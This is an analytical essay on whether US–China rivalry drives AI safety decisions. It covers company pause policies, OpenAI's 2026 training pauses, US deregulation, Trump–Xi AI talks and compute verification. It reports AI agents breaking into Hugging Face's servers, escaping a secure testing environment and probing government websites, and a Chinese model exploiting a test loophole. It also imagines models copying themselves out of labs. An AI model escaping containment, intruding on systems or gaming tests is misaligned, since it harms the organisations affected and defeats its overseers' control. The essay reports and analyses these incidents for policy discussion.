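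On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause promise, and its policy now separates what it will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it says "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

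Three promises about competitors remain. The first two concern models capable enough to replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
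| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise will rarely apply, because OpenAI and Google usually release comparable models within weeks or months of Anthropic. The second lapses if even one competitor is careless, whether that competitor is Chinese or American.

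Anthropic's public explanations were just as general. One executive said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in other circumstances. But it was already free to pause voluntarily, and the 2023 promise was valuable because it required it to do so.

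### Testing, research and secrecy

Evidence that companies have cut back on testing also suggests that they were responding mainly to American rivals. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had reduced the time for some safety tests from months to days. It attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

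Competition from China did put some pressure on release dates. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". But R1 was a free product that had become popular in America, so any company would have wanted to respond, whatever it thought about Chinese power. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, within days, but had already promised it for the end of January.

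Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This is the best-known complaint about neglected safety research, and in it Leike blamed neither China nor the race. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was investing aggressively in alignment research, but gave no figure to show whether this work was getting a larger share of its resources.

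Fear of China has had a clearer effect on secrecy. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after DeepSeek released R1, because it suspected DeepSeek of copying its models. OpenAI kept some of its technology on isolated computers and let fewer employees know about sensitive projects. Anthropic wants the industry to make its most capable models so secure that even thieves backed by "top-tier states" could not steal them. Such security protects the owner's lead and also reduces the danger of misuse, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards.

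Secrecy means that fewer people can check what a company is doing. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share its complete risk reports with all regular staff and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth, and did not mention China. It also wrote that developers under a credible shared safety regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves. Distrust between countries therefore increases the need for secrecy, which a safety agreement could reduce.

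### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that an American company can slow down before China does. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and on 7 August the company concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from scores on their attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

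OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The announcement does not mention China or any rival, although it came a month after Kimi K3 prompted headlines about China catching up. OpenAI did not use the clause that would have let it lower its safeguards in response to competition. In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

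According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident but said the incident had shown how urgent they were. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking.

The safeguards soon proved insufficient, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October. Agents had again escaped from a secure testing environment, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* says they probed government websites. OpenAI then resumed training its frontier models without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

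The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. The first covered only some of OpenAI's training, and the company stressed in its policy newsletter that it had no wish to stop progress. Chinese developers were four to eight months behind, so OpenAI risked only a small part of its lead. It also had its own reasons to stop, since agents that break into other organisations' computers can lead to lawsuits and new laws. The pauses disprove the claim that an American company cannot slow down at all unless China does, but they don't show that a company would stop for a year while Chinese developers carried on.

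OpenAI's leaders have not gone that far either. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward "at all costs" absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026), but he also said that the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against rogue agents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing development through joint action by laboratories, government incentives and international collaboration.

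OpenAI has also been changing its rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but in August it promised to revise the framework. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and that it was writing a framework for this.

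### Washington's reasons for fewer rules

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its requirement to report safety tests. The policy that replaced it, quoted by the AI Now Institute, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". But the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Biden's officials, who had introduced the reporting requirement, had been just as determined to stay ahead of China.

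In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The administration wanted to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", steer federal AI money away from states with AI rules it considered burdensome, and review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations of AI companies. It also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, a change that had little to do with beating China.

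The plan also contained measures that could make AI safer. It called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. It proposed that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Officials who wanted to win a race still supported some safety measures, especially those they could present as national security.

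Supporters of overriding state AI laws relied more heavily on the argument about China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws in a budget bill. Supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China, as Abiri notes. The Senate still removed the ban, by 99 votes to 1, on 1 July. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with America's adversaries. Supporters of an override also complained that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules, an objection that would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

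Some states regulated anyway. California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another in December. OpenAI had cited Chinese competition in 2025 when it asked the White House for relief from state laws. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training. Chinese competition had, if anything, grown stronger by then, but OpenAI's own agents had also broken into another company's servers. OpenAI still wanted the states' rules to lead to a single national standard.

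### Trump on slowing down and guardrails

On 14 September 2026, amid the researchers' public warnings, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. According to a *New York Times* headline cited by Rendall and colleagues, Trump thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. He also boasted that America was "leading China, and all others", and promised that it would keep leading.

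Trump's tone softened over the next two months. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

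In September Trump used America's lead to dismiss calls for a slowdown. By November he accepted guardrails, but only as strict as competition with China allowed. He believed the two countries were competing throughout this period, so that belief cannot explain the change. Public anxiety, the congressional elections and talks with Xi are more likely explanations. His new position also leaves room for rules that cause little delay or that China adopts too.

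### How both countries could become less secure

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025) argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could by reducing danger. Abiri accepts national security as the goal and argues that removing rules undermines it. AI spreads quickly, so dangerous abilities that one country's companies develop soon reach its rivals and criminals. If both countries drop their safeguards to keep up with each other, neither gains a lasting lead and both face more danger.

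Abiri divides the danger into three periods. In the near term, it comes from cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Companies could do more to prevent both if the law made them disclose where content came from and pay for harm. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons that only a few state laboratories can make now. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on AI models would make that harder. In the long term, competitors might hurry to deploy AGI they cannot control, after their governments have given up the means to stop them.

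The argument is strongest for rules that work regardless of who built the model. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a terrorist who used a Chinese model as easily as one who used an American model. Rules for American developers are less effective against misuse. If an unprotected Chinese open-weight model reaches the same level six months later, those rules give about six months to prepare. They can still remove some of the most likely sources of a catastrophe from loss of control, because American companies have the most capable models.

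Abiri's claim that good rules often speed up innovation is less well supported because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A carmaker that has to meet an emissions limit may invent a better engine, but a company that has to prove it can control a superintelligence may find that nobody knows how. The case for such a rule is that stopping development would be worth the delay.

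### Rules in a competing China

China has regulated AI throughout the contest. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register certain generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 services. Chinese developers came within months of the leading American models under these rules, so a government can require checks before release without making its companies uncompetitive.

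Many of China's AI rules serve censorship, since companies must keep their chatbots in line with "core socialist values". A laboratory can train a dangerous model without registering it, as long as it does not offer the model to the public. Chinese officials also worry about slowing their industry, and before adopting the 2023 rules they dropped a demand that companies guarantee the accuracy of generated content. China can therefore regulate AI products while competing, but it has not yet shown that it would hold back its most advanced research.

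### Where China made a difference

| Decision | How China figured in it | Likely importance of China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | The clause names no country | Small: American rivals were reason enough |
| Anthropic's replacement of its pause promise, 2026 | Anthropic spoke of competitors in general | Small, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's tighter security, 2025 | It suspected DeepSeek of copying | Large |
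| Repeal of Biden's AI order, 2025 | Officials spoke of American dominance | Small: the party had promised it on ideological grounds |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | The title announced a race | Mixed: large for export controls and tests of Chinese models, small for the changes to risk guidance |
| Attempts to override state laws, 2025 | Supporters warned of losing to China | Uncertain: business wanted the change anyway |
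| Trump's condition on guardrails, 2026 | America must not fall far behind | Possibly large, once there is a specific rule to decide on |

These judgements rest partly on what people chose to say in public. A company might worry about China without writing it into a safety policy, and a politician might sincerely fear China while also wanting what business wants. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman describe commercial competition, countries' interest in having the most capable AI, and humanity's interest in staying in control as three distinct but overlapping perspectives.

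The race claim's largest effect may have been to keep Congress from passing safety laws, though this would be hard to detect. A federal law that applied to all American developers could reduce the competitive pressure among them. It would also remove much of Anthropic's reason for replacing its promise to pause. The main competitors outside the law would be Chinese, so the objection that China would carry on would then matter more. Congress would have to decide how much of the American lead of four to eight months it was willing to give up for safety.

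## Diplomacy: what negotiations reveal about both sides

If China accepted the same limits as American developers, Congress could slow those developers down without giving up their lead. Neither government has publicly proposed such a deal. In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, and the American treasury secretary said they also wanted humans involved in military decisions. None of this limits how capable an AI either country may build. The talks are weak evidence of either government's intentions, because a government racing to superintelligence could have agreed to all of it.

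### Earlier steps, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm and mentioned problems of control. The declaration did not commit its signatories to any specific action. A smaller group of countries, including the United States but not China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

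American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

Biden and Xi made more progress that November, when they met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022.

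In February 2025 China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and the United States refused to. In July, three days after Trump published his plan for "Winning the Race", the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. An accompanying action plan covered safety, shared infrastructure and help for poorer countries. These proposals would have given China more influence over global rules and strengthened its case against export controls. They set no limit on how powerful AI could become.

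### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of four meetings they expected to hold that year. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published about AI afterwards:

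| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

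The American and Chinese texts are so similar that the two governments probably worked from a common draft. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. This could cause confusion, because a Chinese official who hears about an "SI incident" cannot tell whether it involves an ordinary chatbot or something far more capable.

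The agreement was a small part of the visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists it with tariff cuts and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments". Xinhua also reports that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum could do as much to prevent a war as the AI channel.

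Each government also described the dialogue in a way that suited its existing policy. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in a Chinese state magazine, says the leaders agreed that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". That sounds like a complaint about export controls. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. That position is compatible with a deal between two countries, but probably not with the kind of international organisation that China has proposed.

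China and the United States have held at least one session of the dialogue. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first took place shortly before Xi's visit, during trade talks in the United States. Neither the Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a second session, though "exchange" is a loose term and officials could count the leaders' own conversation as one.

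An advantage of holding the dialogue within the trade talks is that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, meet often and can speak for their leaders. But trade officials are not experts on AI safety, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks. Beijing has used talks as leverage before, when it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

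### The incident channel

The case for a direct channel between the two governments is that a malfunctioning AI may look like an enemy attack. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and a government has minutes to decide whether its rival attacked. In RAND's exercises, players who blamed China for a rogue AI's attack recommended very different responses from those who blamed the AI. A quick message from Beijing might keep Washington from wrongly blaming China.

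However, a government that really had attacked would also deny it, so the message would be useful only if it came with evidence the other side could check, such as records of what the AI had done or instructions for shutting it down. A country that sent such evidence would reveal something about its most advanced systems, perhaps including that it had lost control of one. Both governments would have to agree beforehand on what to send, who would answer and how fast.

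They have published no such rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts before the summit for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts would probably cover an attack on a power grid, but might not cover a model that had copied itself out of a laboratory but had not yet done damage.

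A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She adds that such channels are used only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that companies and researchers also exchange information directly. That could help them fix a shared weakness early, but American companies that accuse Chinese ones of copying their models will be reluctant to explain how those models work.

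### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This time the two sides' accounts are much further apart:

| | American officials | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | No mention |
| Military AI | Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |
| Human control | Bessent discussed it only for military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
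| Next steps on AI | No details | The countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" |
| Form | Spoken remarks | Written summary of what each leader said |

The Chinese column comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the government put on its website that evening. It presents human control of AI as something Xi called for and doesn't say that Trump agreed, though it does say "agreed" about a plan to work on the relationship in general. In that text, Xi wants to guard against AI's "safety risks", but a longer version that Xinhua published less than an hour later has "security risks". Both presumably translate *anquan*, which can mean either, and the translators, like foreign readers, seem to have been unsure which sense Xi meant.

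Trump's remark is just as vague. Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent was more specific the next day, when he told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower rule would allow a machine to choose individual targets in a battle that a person had ordered. The word "involved" in the broader version is vague, since it could describe a general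 who weighs the options for an hour or a junior officer who has five seconds to press a button.

Voice of America reported that the agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The narrower promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in 2024 is firmer because both governments wrote it down.

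The competition continued throughout. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

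### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, in the same days that its minister of state security published his warning about AI. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they might be expected to welcome a slowdown. That month China also released a third version of its AI safety framework, in both Chinese and English. Thorbecke reports that the framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control.

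The calls to slow down came from American researchers and campaigners, while the president was calling their fears a hoax. Beijing therefore rejected an idea that Washington had not proposed, which is weaker evidence of its intentions than refusing a formal proposal would be. However, a formal proposal would meet some of the same objections. Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Four years of American chip controls give it some grounds for that suspicion.

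A laggard also has reason to fear that any freeze would make its position permanent. How much China would lose depends on what the two countries froze:

- If both stopped training more capable models at once, America would keep a lead of four to eight months for as long as the agreement lasted.
- If both stopped adding computing power, America would keep perhaps five times as much as China, judging by the rough estimates for 2025.
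- If both could build up to a common ceiling, such as the ability of today's best American model, China could catch up within a year and America would lose its lead.

China would prefer the ceiling, while the United States would prefer one of the freezes. A deal might have to compensate the side that gave up more, for example by relaxing chip controls in return for inspections.

China's history with nuclear test bans suggests that it can accept limits on a weapon after it has caught up far enough to feel safe. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet built a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first weapon the following year. In 1996, once it had a working arsenal and had finished a last series of tests, it signed a treaty to ban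 all nuclear tests. If China takes the same view of AI, agreement will become easier as it catches up with the United States, but by then both countries will have more dangerous models.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, gave another version of the laggard's argument. According to Thorbecke, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks. Huawei makes chips for those developers, so Xu gains if they speed up. But he may be right that people take a danger more seriously after an accident of their own. Thorbecke thinks China may have one soon, because its companies are investing heavily in AI agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already exploited a loophole in a test environment.

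Washington has its own reasons for refusing. Trump opposes strict rules at home and is unlikely to accept them from abroad. American companies would lose revenue and their lead. Officials also doubt that China would keep its word. AsiaOne reports that in September the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in April "baseless". Even an official who feared superintelligence could reasonably refuse a deal that relied only on trust.

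### What a limit would need to be checked

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware, which makes a limit on it easier to check than a limit on software research. The computing power that goes into a training run is roughly

chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Such a run would need about 150 megawatts of electricity, and inspectors could hardly miss a building that used that much. An agreement could therefore set a maximum number of operations and check it in several ways:

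| What to check | How | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in each country | Sales records from the few companies that make them, then spot checks | American export licences, but no shared count |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Satellites and some power figures, but no right to visit |
| Large training runs | Developers' reports, checked against records from the chips | Some domestic reporting rules, but no exchange between the governments |
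| Abilities of models | Tests by both governments | American and British tests of published Chinese models |

Each check covers a weakness in another. A count alone would miss smuggled chips. Researchers in Washington estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If that estimate is right and those chips were as powerful as the ones in the example, China could do the whole run on uncounted hardware. Satellites and electricity records might reveal the building but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, inspectors would need records from the chips themselves and a way to read them without learning the developer's secrets. Engineers have proposed such methods, but no government relies on them yet.

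The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, after two years a developer would need only about 11,000 chips to do what now takes 100,000, and could hide them more easily. Developers might also split a training run among several smaller sites.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle to verification than engineering. In 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained tracking or shut-off devices. Beijing is unlikely to accept monitoring hardware that only Americans designed, and American laboratories would be just as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres. But such reluctance can fade. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War, then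 accepted them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

If the countries face a trust dilemma, even a rough count of chips might be enough of a check, but a prisoner's dilemma would call for most of the checks in the table.

### Shared fear or cheap talk

The two governments probably share a fear of cyberattacks and accidental war, which is enough to justify a hotline but not a limit on superintelligence. A more hopeful reading is that both also fear losing control of AI and have begun to cooperate on it, but the evidence for this is stronger on the Chinese side. Xi has raised human control with Trump at two successive meetings, and Chinese regulators had been writing about it for two years before that, so his remarks were more than diplomatic courtesy. On the American side, Bessent put effort into the incident channel, but the American proposal concerned threats to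 national security, and Trump had just dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity.

Neither country has delayed a model, shared a test result or given up any chips because of the talks. The article *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) calls Xi's visit to Washington "marked more by pomp than substance". The results so far support the sceptical view that the talks required little of either country and changed nothing. But the talks are only months old, and most arms control began with a small first step. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting their nuclear missiles.

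The sceptical reading does not support the race claim either, because two governments that compete over chips and trade would prefer talks that require no concessions, whether or not they wanted superintelligence.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that defined an AI incident, or put the promise about military AI in writing, would slightly support the hopeful reading, as would a dialogue that had a fixed schedule and included safety researchers. It would be stronger evidence if one government used the channel to report an embarrassing accident of its own, such as a model that had escaped from a laboratory. The best evidence would be a step that sacrificed secrecy or speed, such as an exchange of figures on large training runs, a visit by foreign inspectors to a data centre, or a delay to a new model that both countries honoured.

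The sceptics would gain support if the dialogue lapsed over tariffs or Taiwan, as earlier talks did, or if a serious incident occurred and nobody used the channel. It would be stronger evidence for their view if either government refused to discuss even a verified limit on equal terms, especially if that government was also gathering chips and researchers into a secret national project.
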